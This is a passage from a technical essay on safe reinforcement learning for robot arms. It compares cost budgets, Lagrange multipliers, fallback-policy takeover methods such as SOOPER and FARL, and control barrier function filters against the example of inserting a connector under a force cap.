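and stays close to the old one, since the estimate is unreliable further away. If the old policy costs 0.008 per episode and a proposed change would add 0.005, the algorithm makes a smaller change.

CPO therefore doesn't have to wait for a multiplier to build up, but its protection depends on how accurate its cost estimates are. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) reports that methods of this kind enforce the budget poorly when the estimated cost is far from the real one. A robot that has never jammed the plug has no data for estimating the cost of jamming. CPO also takes a lot of computation, because each update involves a large system of equations in the policy's parameters.

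Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, propose a cheaper remedy. They keep the multiplier and add a squared penalty that applies only when the policy is over budget. With a single constraint and $\phi=J_C(\pi)-d$, the objective is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\phi-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\max(0,\phi)^2 .$$

In this formula $\beta$ is the weight of the squared penalty, not a KL coefficient. Differentiating the objective shows that the penalty changes the effective weight on cost from $\lambda$ to $\lambda+\beta\max(0,\phi)$. In the training run above, $\phi$ was 0.19 after the first batch. With $\beta=2$, the effective weight would immediately be 0.38, enough to make hard pushes not worthwhile. Without the penalty, this took 16 updates. A further version, momentum regulation, also raises $\lambda$ when the cost is increasing and lowers it when the cost is decreasing, which damps the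 oscillation.

Ding and colleagues prove that a finite $\beta$ is enough for solutions of this objective to match those of the original constrained problem, provided that $\lambda$ is near its correct value. They also prove that training converges towards such solutions under standard assumptions, including step sizes that shrink over time. Both results are about the final solution, so they don't limit the cost during training.

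Their hardware test is the closest in this literature to the connector case. A robot had to press a gear onto a shaft while turning it until the teeth engaged. The policy trained entirely in simulation, with a budget that allowed forces above 15 N in at most 0.2 per cent of time steps, and then ran on the real robot without further training. The force figures are means and standard deviations over successful trials only.

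| Method | Success in 20 trials | Peak force | Completion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, no force constraint | 30% | 53.4 ± 8.4 N | 9.1 s |
| PPO-EAL | 80% | 28.7 ± 5.7 N | 11.3 s |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | About the same as PPO-EAL | 21.5 ± 4.8 N | 9.3 s |

The best version cut peak force by 60 per cent and more than doubled success, which is impressive, but every mean peak force is still above the 15 N threshold. If the peaks were roughly normally distributed, about nine in ten successful trials with the gentlest policy exceeded it. The table leaves out failed trials, which may have been worse.

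Some of this gap probably comes from differences between the simulator and the real robot, but the budget would allow much of it. In a 500-step insertion, 0.2 per cent is one step, so a policy could exceed the threshold once in every insertion and still meet its budget. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their CMDP provides only soft constraints, and plan to add a shield to obtain rigorous guarantees.

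### What the average allows

Expected cost is an average over episodes, so a policy that meets a budget of 0.01 could still crack 100 sockets in a day of 10,000 insertions.

Discounting can make the budget looser still. Many CMDPs, including the one in *SafeVLA*, multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, like the reward. Contact comes late in an insertion, and with $\gamma=0.99$ a violation at step 400 counts as only 0.018. A budget of 0.01 would therefore allow such a violation in 56 per cent of insertions. Leaving the cost undiscounted, as Jiang and colleagues do, avoids this.

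### Why not set the budget to zero?

A cost that can't be negative has an average of zero only if it is zero with probability one. A budget of $d=0$ therefore expresses the hard limit, but it is difficult to reach a policy that meets it and to know that training has done so.

Theorems about multipliers usually assume that some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. No policy can meet this assumption when the budget is zero, because costs are never negative. The term $\hat J_C-0$ in the update rule is therefore never negative either, so $\lambda$ never falls, and every violation, including one caused by a faulty sensor reading, makes the policy permanently more cautious.

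There may also be no finite penalty weight that prevents every violation. Suppose the robot can choose its approach speed freely, and a speed that breaks the cap with probability $x$ earns $\sqrt{x}$ more reward. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the penalised gain is $\sqrt{x}-\lambda x$, which is greatest at $x=1/(4\lambda^2)$. A weight of 10 gives a violation rate of 0.25 per cent and a weight of 100 gives 0.0025 per cent, but no finite weight gives zero. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a linear programme and a sufficient finite weight exists. That result doesn't cover robot actions, because they are continuous.

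Allowing the cost to be negative would restore the slack, but the budget would no longer limit the force at each step. If the cost were $F_t-5$ N, for example, 499 steps at 4.9 N would offset a single step at almost 55 N.

In experiments, agents trained with very small budgets often exceeded them. Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, and neither CPO nor PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reached zero violations. Ding and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with limits on joint position, speed and torque. When they allowed torque violations in only one step in 100,000, all four runs missed that target by factors of about 4 to 16. With a looser torque budget of 5 in 100,000, their best version met all three limits in two of five runs, narrowly missed in one and clearly missed in two. Raising the squared penalty to 50 and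 100 times its usual weight didn't help either, because the robot then broke limits that it had previously respected.

Even if training found a policy that never exceeded the cap, the robot's record could not prove it. As calculated earlier, a thousand insertions without a violation still leave a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 0.3 per cent on the violation rate. More insertions without a violation would lower that limit, but no finite number would bring it to zero.

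The problem is worse during learning, because each update produces a new policy with no record. If the algorithm updates the policy after every 20 insertions, each policy has at most 20 clean insertions before it is replaced, which is consistent with a violation rate of 14 per cent. A run of 1,000 clean insertions would be evidence about the average violation rate of 50 different policies, but very little evidence about the next one.

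### When no fixed weighting gives the right policy

Even when the budget is positive and a policy meets it comfortably, a multiplier may fail to produce that policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small example in which an agent moves between a base, $R_0$, and two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base.

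Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Now try to get this behaviour from a weighted reward, with 1 for each step at the base and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the regions:

- If both weights are below 1, the agent leaves each region immediately. It spends half its time at the base, and the other half is too little for two regions that need two-thirds between them.
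- If either weight is above 1, the agent settles in the region with the larger weight and never returns to the base.
- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, it never visits the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward, so training has no reason to prefer the right one.

Updating the multipliers doesn't solve this. They hover around 1 while the policy switches between extremes, so stopping training at any point produces one of those extremes.

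Calvo-Fullana and colleagues keep updating the multipliers after training ends. The policy receives the current multipliers as an extra input and learns the best behaviour for each setting. While the agent runs, the multiplier for a neglected region rises until the agent goes there, then falls. They prove that, with probability one, the long-run averages meet the constraints, and that the expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most a small margin, which shrinks with the step size. The proof requires bounded rewards, unbiased estimates and a policy that satisfies every constraint with slack. The last condition rules out a budget of zero.

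For the connector, this remedy would work as proved and still break sockets. In the earlier training run, the robot gains from a hard push exactly when $\lambda$ is below 0.3. If the robot updates $\lambda$ after each insertion, a clean insertion lowers it by $0.01\eta$ and a violation raises it by $0.99\eta$. The robot would settle into a cycle of 99 gentle insertions followed by one hard push, so its average violation rate would exactly meet the 1% budget.

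### Putting the remaining budget into the state

Another group of methods applies the budget to each episode instead of the average. Sauté RL, which Sootla and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the policy the remaining budget as an extra input. Each cost reduces this amount, and when it falls below zero, a large penalty replaces the reward. The aim is almost-sure safety, meaning that with probability one no episode goes over budget.

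Jiang and colleagues do much the same with the cost accumulated so far. If $D(\tau)$ is the total cost of episode $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ its ordinary return, the new return is

$$\tilde R(\tau)=\begin{cases}R(\tau) & \text{if } D(\tau)\le d,\\ R(\tau)-\lambda D(\tau) & \text{if } D(\tau)>d.\end{cases}$$

A clean episode can no longer compensate for a bad one, because the penalty applies to each episode separately. Jiang and colleagues prove that with an infinite $\lambda$, the optimal policy never exceeds the budget in any episode. They also prove bounds for finite penalties, using a simple argument. If ignoring the budget earns at most $G$ more reward per episode, and each episode over budget incurs a penalty of $P$, then a policy that goes over in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes loses $\alpha P$ and gains at most $G$, so the optimal policy has $\alpha\le G/P$. For example, if pushing hard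 earns at most 0.3 more reward per insertion and the penalty is 300, the optimal policy goes over budget in at most one insertion in 1,000.

The extra input is most useful when the robot can use up its budget gradually. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must not run out of charge before it reaches a charging station. The car can use its battery level to decide when to stop taking detours. With a force cap, the budget is zero from the start, and the extra input stays the same until the first violation, when the socket may already be broken. The robot can't use this input to detect that the force is approaching 5 N, although it could use a force reading.

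These theorems also describe the optimal policy, but a learner has to run worse policies to find it. In one of the accompanying algorithms, the robot chooses actions purely by estimated value and relies on past penalties to steer it away from violations. Whenever recent episodes have stayed within budget, the algorithm also weakens the penalty by multiplying $\lambda$ by 0.95, down to a minimum, so that the policy doesn't become too cautious.

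### Cost budgets for vision-language-action models

Zhang and colleagues recently applied these ideas to a large pretrained robot policy, fine-tuning a VLA for a simulated mobile robot that finds and picks up objects in homes. They used 150,000 generated indoor scenes and deliberately included hazards such as narrow corners, tightly packed fragile objects and knives near table edges. Each violation has a cost of 1, and a Lagrange multiplier weighs the costs against task reward. They compared the result with FLaRe, which fine-tunes for the task alone, and FLaRe-RS, a variant that subtracts safety costs from the reward. Each entry gives the success rate, then the average cost per episode.

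| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 86.5%, 1.9 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 |
| Pick up an object | 92.8%, 0.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 |
| Find and pick up | 63.7%, 8.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 |

Total cost over the three tasks was 84 per cent lower than with FLaRe, and success was slightly higher. The fixed penalty in FLaRe-RS reduced success on two tasks and left costs much higher on all three, which is good evidence for using an adjustable multiplier instead. However, the safest policy still averaged about eight violations per episode on the hardest task. *VLSA* (2025) criticises this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective, with no mechanism that enforces a boundary while the robot runs.

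The number of violations is also a poor measure for a force cap. By that measure, ten steps at 5.5 N are worse than one step at 60 N, though only the 60 N step is likely to crack the housing.

The violations during SafeVLA's training all happened in a simulator. *SafeDojo* replaces most of the simulator with a learned world model, which predicts video of the results of the robot's actions. One network estimates from the predicted images whether the task is succeeding, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step. The policy trains on these predictions, with a multiplier that keeps the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities below 0.2. For each group of four tasks, the world model and the safety network learned from 1,500 simulated recordings, half of which contained collisions. The only data from the real robot were collision-free demonstrations.

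This avoids all physical violations during policy training, a considerable advantage over training on the real robot. When obstacles stood near the target, SafeDojo succeeded without a collision in 53 per cent of simulated attempts, compared with 45 per cent for SafeVLA and 39 per cent for the starting policy. With obstacles in new positions, the two trained methods were nearly equal at just under 50 per cent. On a real Franka arm, SafeDojo completed 76 per cent of attempts across five tasks, and 70 per cent without a collision.

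The budget in *SafeDojo* limits the cost predicted by its world model, and the paper warns that meeting this budget doesn't establish that the original constraint holds in deployment. The selected policy had an average predicted cost of 0.10, half the budget, yet in the main simulated test about 11 per cent of attempts completed the task after hitting something. The paper also notes that its collision labels don't capture contact force. That would be a serious weakness for the connector, because pushes of 3 N and 30 N can look the same on video.

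Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, object to weighing cost against reward everywhere. A multiplier makes the policy timid in states where nothing can go wrong, yet may still be too weak where something can. Their method instead estimates whether the robot can stay safe from its current state. If $\ell(s)$ is a safety margin that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, the quantity to learn is

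$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \gamma^t\,\ell(s_t).$$

Because the value is a minimum, one bad moment makes it negative, however well the rest of the episode goes, so it suits a hard limit much better than a sum does. Where the safety estimate is well above zero, training optimizes only task reward. Elsewhere, training disregards reward and changes the policy's action in the direction that raises the safety estimate. A vision-language model supplies the margins by scoring camera images for dangers such as nearby obstacles.

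The table gives the average cost per episode in five simulated environments, followed by the share of episodes that reached the goal without any violation.

| Environment | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car | 45.7, 8% | 2.7, 22% | 1.3, 32% |
| Small wheeled robot | 22.2, 30% | 14.6, 34% | 6.9, 54% |
| Household navigation | 13.2, 45% | 1.8, 59% | 1.4, 68% |
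| Household fetching | 14.1, 15% | 9.0, 34% | 5.5, 49% |
| Franka arm reaching | 45.0, 10% | 13.4, 34% | 3.5, 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 per cent relative to SafeVLA, but the reductions in these five environments average about 47 per cent. They also claim zero cost for the simple car, but the cost in their results is 1.3. The improvement is still clear and appears in every environment. To check that the improvement came from separating the two goals, they ran a test on the wheeled robot with the same safety estimate used as an ordinary penalty. Safe success fell from 54 to 33 per cent, and cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8.

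They also replaced the graded margins with a binary collision signal. On the Franka arm, cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but safe success also fell, from 45 to 25 per cent, because the policy became too cautious to reach its goal. For the connector, a force sensor would provide a graded margin without a vision-language model, since $5-F_t$ is how far the measured force is below the cap.

ShieldVLA uses its safety estimate to shape the policy during training, but nothing checks the finished policy's actions at run time. Tayal and Nambi have not tested it on physical robots yet, and they note that the estimate needs plenty of experience near the safety boundary. Gathering that experience on a real connector would mean repeatedly pressing with close to 5 N, with nothing to stop the robot from exceeding that limit.

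## Can the pretrained policy take over when risk rises?

The pretrained policy could stay on the robot, unchanged, as a cautious fallback policy that takes control when the learning policy's next action looks too risky. Unlike in the methods described so far, the learning policy could then differ greatly from the pretrained policy, as long as the robot can still switch back in time. The pessimistic imitator described earlier also gives up control in doubtful states, but to a person.

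Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, develop this idea into an algorithm named SOOPER and give a proof that it stays safe throughout learning. They train their fallback policy, which they call the prior, in a simulator or on recorded data. This training has to make the prior cautious, even if it then does the task slowly.

### How SOOPER decides when to hand over

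SOOPER works with a CMDP, so each step has a cost and the total cost has a budget $d$. While the robot practises, the algorithm learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In practice, the model is an ensemble of neural networks trained separately on the same task. The average of their predictions is the forecast, and the spread, $\sigma$, measures its uncertainty.

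Before the robot executes an action $a$, the algorithm estimates the cost of taking that action once and then following the prior for the rest of the episode:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\big(c_k+\lambda\,\|\sigma_k\|\big)\Big].$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight on uncertainty, not a Lagrange multiplier. It makes the estimate pessimistic, because a step that the model can't predict well counts as costly even if the forecast looks harmless. The prior takes over at step $t$ if

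$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{k}c_k+\gamma^{t}\,Q(s_t,a_t)\;\ge\; d,$$

that is, if the cost so far plus the predicted cost reaches the budget. It then keeps control until the episode ends.

For the connector, suppose the cost of each step is the number of newtons by which the force exceeds 3 N, and the budget for an insertion is 2. A single step above 5 N would have a cost greater than 2, so an insertion that stays within the budget never exceeds the 5 N cap. The table shows one insertion, with invented numbers and no discounting.

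| Step | Cost so far | Forecast cost | Charge for uncertainty | Total | In control | Force after the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approach | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Learner | 0 N |
| 2. Plug meets the rim | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Learner | 3.5 N |
| 3. Slide towards the opening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Learner | 3.4 N |
| 4. Push with the plug tilted | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 2.3 | Prior | – |

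At step 4, the forecast alone would give a total of 1.5, which is within the budget, so the learner would push. But the robot has rarely pushed a tilted plug, so the networks' predictions differ, and the penalty for uncertainty takes the total over the budget. The prior takes control and finishes the insertion more slowly.

The check at step 3 covered one more action by the learner followed by the prior, so when the check at step 4 failed, the prior started from a state that the step 3 check had already taken into account. This is also why the learner can visit states that the prior would avoid.

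Discounting weakens this check late in an episode, as it does for other cost budgets. With $\gamma=0.99$, a forecast that exceeded the 3 N threshold by 50 N at step 400 would add only 0.9 to the total, so an engineer would need a discount factor much closer to 1.

### Learning to avoid takeovers

A takeover protects the robot but slows it down, and a learner that triggered one in every insertion would never do better than the prior. SOOPER therefore trains the learner on episodes simulated by the learned model. If the takeover rule would apply, the episode ends, and the final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from that point.

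Suppose a hard push would finish the task for a reward of 0.78, but it triggers a takeover, after which the pretrained policy would earn at least 0.45. In the simulated episode, the hard push is worth 0.45. If a careful route without a takeover is worth 0.7, the learner learns to take that route instead. The training problem no longer has a constraint, so ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier.

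When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, costs stayed high on a pole-balancing task and a simulated race car. The learner could not learn that the actions it preferred would make the prior take over, so it kept proposing them. With the early endings, the number of takeovers fell during training.

The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. New data there reduce $\sigma$, which lowers the pessimistic cost and lets the learner do more before the prior takes over. On the connector, this bonus would encourage the robot to try unfamiliar kinds of contact, and only the takeover rule would restrain it.

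### What the theorem says, and what it assumes

According to the safety theorem, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. This is a much stronger claim than the results for Lagrange multipliers, which describe only the end of training. It rests on five assumptions:

- The random disturbance at each step is independent Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Wendl and colleagues say that somewhat more general noise would also do.
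- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, which means that their outputs change at most in proportion to a change in the state or action.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of smooth functions, with a known limit on their complexity.
- The prior meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. In every state, its expected cost is also no higher than that of the best policy that meets the budget.
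- The model is calibrated. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics lie within its stated uncertainty for every state and action, in every episode.

Contact fits the smoothness assumptions poorly. In the spring model, the force on steel is zero until the plug touches, then rises by 80 N per millimetre. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, but only with a very large constant, which the engineer would have to know in advance for the stiffest part the robot might touch. In a real impact, the velocity changes almost instantly. A cost of 1 for each step above the cap violates the condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at 5 N, so the example above measures cost in newtons instead. The cost in the race-car experiments also jumps at the edge of each obstacle, so the theory does not cover those experiments.

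Calibration is hard to check in states the robot hasn't visited. Networks in an ensemble can agree with each other and all be wrong, and Rudner and colleagues found that ensembles didn't cure the overconfidence of imitation policies away from their data. The theorem compensates with a very large $\lambda$. Its formula is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_\omega},$$

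where $\bar C$ depends on the largest possible cost, $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence bounds and $\sigma_\omega$ is the size of the noise. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar C=1$, $n=9$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_\omega=0.1$, the weight is about 7,900, and an uncertainty of only 0.0001 at one step adds 0.8 to the predicted cost. A robot with that setting would hand over almost at once. The experiments treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable setting, and lower values gave better task performance.

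Even if every assumption holds, the theorem limits only the average cost, so like any budget on expected cost, it allows occasional severe violations. The "high probability" in the theorem refers to whether the model is calibrated, not to whether a given insertion stays below the cap. For undiscounted costs, Markov's inequality gives a rough conversion. If a violation costs at least 2 and the expected cost is at most $d$, then at most a fraction $d/2$ of insertions contain a violation. Holding violations to one insertion in a thousand would take a budget of 0.002, which leaves the learner very little room to act. With a budget of zero, the learner never acts, because the rule hands control to the prior whenever the estimated total cost reaches $d$, and that total can't be negative. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints that hold with high probability in particular states to future work.

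The proof also appears to have a gap, which matters most for rare, severe violations. Suppose the budget is 0.02, the model is perfect, and each of the learner's actions has a 0.5 per cent chance of a slip that raises the force to 6 N, for a cost of 3. Suppose also that the prior incurs no further cost afterwards. The expected cost of one more action is 0.015, so the rule allows it. If the plug doesn't slip, the cost so far is still zero at the next step, so the rule allows another. Over 200 steps, the chance of a slip is 63 per cent. Even with a discount of 0.99, the expected cost is 0.94, which is 47 times the budget.

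The algorithm adds up the costs that have occurred but fails to count the risks it has already taken. The proof bounds the expected cost of a takeover at a given step, but on the robot the timing of the takeover depends partly on bad luck. This gap disappears if the dynamics are deterministic. It also matters less when the budget covers many small costs, rather than one large cost such as a cracked housing, because the running total then triggers a takeover before the excess grows large.

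### Tests in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, navigation and driving. They trained each prior in one version of the simulator and continued learning in another with different physics. Over five runs per task, SOOPER stayed within its safety budget throughout learning on all five tasks. Its final performance matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within the budget. The researchers measured safety by the highest cost recorded during training, but each recorded cost was an average over 128 trajectories, so a single bad trajectory would barely change it.

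The method also worked when the prior came from two million recorded steps, and when the policy received three small greyscale images instead of exact positions. The cost also stayed within budget when random noise changed each action by up to an eighth of its full range in either direction. This is encouraging because the noise violates the theorem's assumption about disturbances.

In another test, they halved the goal size in a navigation task. A simpler fallback that only braked the robot also kept it within budget, but learning was slower than with a pretrained prior. Policies that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. The prior therefore helps with learning as well as safety, because it gives the learner a good starting point.

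The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. With a prior from a simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward over five runs while the measured cost stayed within budget throughout learning. With a prior trained on 25,000 real steps, about ten minutes of driving, it also improved without exceeding its budget. This is the best evidence yet that a learning robot can keep to a cost budget from the first episode. However, the cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so gentle contact added little to the total, and the published curves show averages over runs rather than individual collisions.

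### FARL and the recovery policy

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, tested a takeover method called FARL on a robot arm that was improving a pretrained policy, which is closer to the connector case. FARL offers no safety guarantee, but they count failures directly, focusing on those that need human intervention, such as breaking an object or pushing it out of reach.

FARL builds on *Recovery RL* (2020), which splits the work between two policies. A task policy pursues only reward, and a recovery policy takes over when a violation is likely. A safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a proposed action, decides between them. The usual critic learns the equation

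$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

where $c_t$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The recovery policy can learn by treating a low critic score as its reward, as in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). In its physical experiments, *Recovery RL* achieved about three times as good a trade-off between successes and violations as earlier methods.

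Li and colleagues replace this critic with a world model that predicts a limited number of steps ahead. At each step, the model simulates what would happen if the task policy carried on, and adds up the discounted probabilities of failure. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. The task policy resumes when the predicted risk falls, whereas SOOPER's prior keeps control for the rest of the episode.

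Fine-tuning changes the pretrained task policy, so FARL needs a separate policy for recovery. In simulation, this recovery policy learned from 120 demonstrations of escaping from near-failure situations, and the world model learned from 20,000 to 200,000 recorded steps that included failures. Li and colleagues freeze both during online training. They had too little failure data to keep training the recovery policy, and found that freezing it made exploration safer.

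They also built FailureBench, a set of four simulated tasks in which certain mistakes would require a person to step in. The table gives the average number of episodes with a failure during a million steps of online training. The last two columns come from tests in which they replaced one part of FARL with an alternative.

| Task | What counts as failure | FARL | With *Recovery RL*'s critic | With planning instead of a recovery policy |
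|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded push | Puck leaves the workspace | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded soccer | Ball leaves the boundary | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile push | Object hits a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed push | Contact with a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

Compared with the same fine-tuning method without takeovers, FARL reduced failures by 43.6 per cent on average and by up to 65.8 per cent. Both of its parts help, and looking ahead with a model matters most when a ball is rolling. But the fragile object still hit the wall about once every 295 steps, which would be too often for any factory if each hit broke a connector.

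On a real Franka arm, FARL reduced failures by 73.1 per cent over 50 training episodes for each of three tasks. Recording all the demonstrations, including deliberate failures, took a person only 30 to 60 minutes per task. However, 50 episodes are too few to show that the failure rate is low.

Li and colleagues report an average performance improvement of 11.3 per cent, which matches FARL's gain over its own starting scores. By the same calculation, fine-tuning without takeovers gained more, at 15 per cent, but it started from lower scores, and FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks.

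Methods with cost budgets did poorly from the same starting point. On the bounded push, for example, FARL reached an average return of 4,594, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reached 421 and CPO reached 156. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods move the policy away from its pretrained behaviour before it can benefit from that behaviour. A takeover leaves the task policy free to maximise reward, which may explain much of the difference.

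FARL also has a theorem, but it is about learning speed. It shows that replacing risky actions with recovery actions improves the policy faster if the recovery policy is usually safe and safe actions are also better for the task. The second condition fails in the connector example, where a hard push seats the plug sooner and earns more reward.

SOOPER and FARL also differ in what they predict. FARL predicts what will happen if the learner continues, and relies on the recovery policy to handle any danger. SOOPER predicts what will happen if the prior policy takes over after the next action, so it rates an action as riskier if it leads to a state where the prior would behave badly. SOOPER's check is better for a hard limit because a warning is useful only if the fallback can still prevent a violation.

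### When takeover comes too late

Some states lead to a violation whatever the robot does next. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, call them irrecoverable and give the example of a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb. The pretrained policy has to take over before the robot enters such a state. Sue and colleagues prove that a perfect critic would ensure this, but state that the guarantee doesn't hold when the learned critic is imperfect. Raising the threshold for accepting an action helps in practice but causes more takeovers.

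For a stiff arm close to a steel surface, the irrecoverable region begins before contact. As calculated earlier, an arm approaching at 5 mm/s moves another 0.18 mm before it responds to a command, but the force reaches 5 N at a depth of only 0.063 mm. The prior must therefore take over at least 0.12 mm before the plug touches. At that point a force sensor reads zero, just as it does 10 mm away. If the arm approached at about 1.7 mm/s instead, the prior could take over at first touch and still keep the force within the cap, provided the sensor reacts instantly.

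This limits what a critic can do with force readings alone. *SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) presents the takeover method closest to the connector case, using an arm that moves through a maze by touch. The method sets a threshold on measured contact force, and both the critic and the recovery policy receive only the six readings of a force and torque sensor. The researchers left out the arm's position so that the critic wouldn't memorise where the walls were. A rising force gives some warning in a maze, where contact is almost continuous, but no warning of the first impact on a hard socket. The critic also learned from scripted collisions, which were acceptable because they happened in simulation.

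A critic's discount factor can also delay the warning. With illustrative values of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}=0.8$ and a threshold of 0.3, a violation that is certain to occur in ten steps scores only 0.11. The score doesn't exceed the threshold until five steps before the violation, or 0.1 seconds at 50 Hz.

How often the robot checks for risk matters just as much. FARL runs at about 5 Hz, which leaves a fifth of a second between checks, as in Xu and colleagues' system. At 5 mm/s the arm moves 1 mm in that time, enough to produce 80 N of force on steel. An action can be safe when the critic checks it and become dangerous before it ends. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) therefore moves the critic into the fast control loop. In its navigation test, the controller splits each action into as many as 15 small movements and the critic checks each one. If the risk is too high, the recovery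 policy replaces the rest of the action. *Bresa* reports fewer violations than with a single check at the start of each action, though faster checks don't remove the arm's own delay.

Even if the fallback takes control in time, it may do the wrong thing. For example, if the learner has wedged the plug at an angle, a pretrained policy may well keep pushing. Safety training doesn't rule this out, since Cao and colleagues' pretrained policy had safety training and still often collided in unfamiliar set-ups. A policy is a suitable fallback only if it has been trained and tested from the states in which the learner will leave the robot, including bad ones.

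Even stopping can be the wrong response. Braking is a reasonable fallback for a wheeled robot, but an arm under position control keeps pressing on a surface if its target lies behind it. For the arm, the fallback has to move the target back out along a path that doesn't bend the pins.

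## Can a filter on each action enforce the limit while the policy still learns?

When SOOPER judges an action too risky, it hands the rest of the episode to another policy. A safety filter makes a smaller correction. It checks each proposed action and changes it only if it would break the limit. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, built an early filter of this kind for robot reinforcement learning. If the policy proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the robot executes

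$$a_{\text{exec}}=\arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|a'-a\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of actions that satisfy the constraints in that state. The robot therefore executes the permitted action nearest to the proposed one, and an action that is already permitted passes unchanged. When the constraints are linear in the action, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Pham and colleagues enforced 36 limits on joint position, speed and torque and 20 on collisions, at a cost of about 4 milliseconds per step.

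A filter's great advantage for enforcing a hard limit is that its guarantee doesn't depend on what the policy has learned. The guarantee holds even if the policy is half trained, the reward favours hard pushes and the exploration noise is large, as long as the filter acts after the noise is added. The difficulty is working out which actions are safe.

### A barrier in one dimension

Suppose an arm moves towards a wall and each action sets its speed, $v$. Let $h$ be the remaining gap. The gap shrinks at the speed of the arm, so $\dot h=-v$. A control barrier function is a function of the state, here $h$, that is positive in safe states and may fall only at a limited rate:

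$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h .$$

The constant $\alpha$ is positive and has units of "per second". Substituting $\dot h=-v$ gives $v\le\alpha h$, so the arm can move fast when it is far from the wall, but its speed limit shrinks in proportion to the gap. If the condition always holds, then $h(t)\ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$. The right side never reaches zero, so the arm never reaches the wall.

With a gap of 2 mm and $\alpha=5$ per second, the highest permitted speed is 10 mm/s. If the policy proposes 20 mm/s, the filter reduces it to 10 mm/s, the nearest permitted speed. At 50 steps per second, the arm moves 0.2 mm in one step, which leaves a gap of 1.8 mm and a new limit of 9 mm/s. If the policy had proposed 6 mm/s, or a retreat, the filter would have changed nothing.

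This argument assumes that the filter uses the true gap and that the arm immediately moves at the commanded speed. The filter must also run often enough. At the highest permitted speed, each step multiplies the gap by $1-\alpha\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the step's duration. That factor is 0.9 in the example, but with $\alpha=100$ it would be $-1$, and a single step could carry the arm 2 mm past the wall. Finally, at least one permitted action must exist, and in this example one does because the arm can always stop.

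### Why a safe next step is not enough

A real arm can't stop instantly. Suppose it is moving at 100 mm/s, 3 mm from the wall, and can brake at no more than 1,000 mm/s². It will move 2 mm in the next step, so a filter that checks only the next position would let it continue. But stopping takes $v^2/2a=5$ mm, so the arm is already in an irrecoverable state. Braking fully would only reduce the impact speed to 63 mm/s.

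The filter must therefore permit an action only if it leaves a safe way to continue. Here that means braking fully, so the highest acceptable speed with 3 mm left to stop is $\sqrt{2\times1000\times3}$, or 77 mm/s.

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, build this look-ahead into the barrier by limiting acceleration. For a single joint or direction with position limit $x_{\max}$, their condition is

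$$\ddot x\le-\lambda\dot x+\frac{\lambda^2}{4\zeta^2}\,(x_{\max}-x),$$

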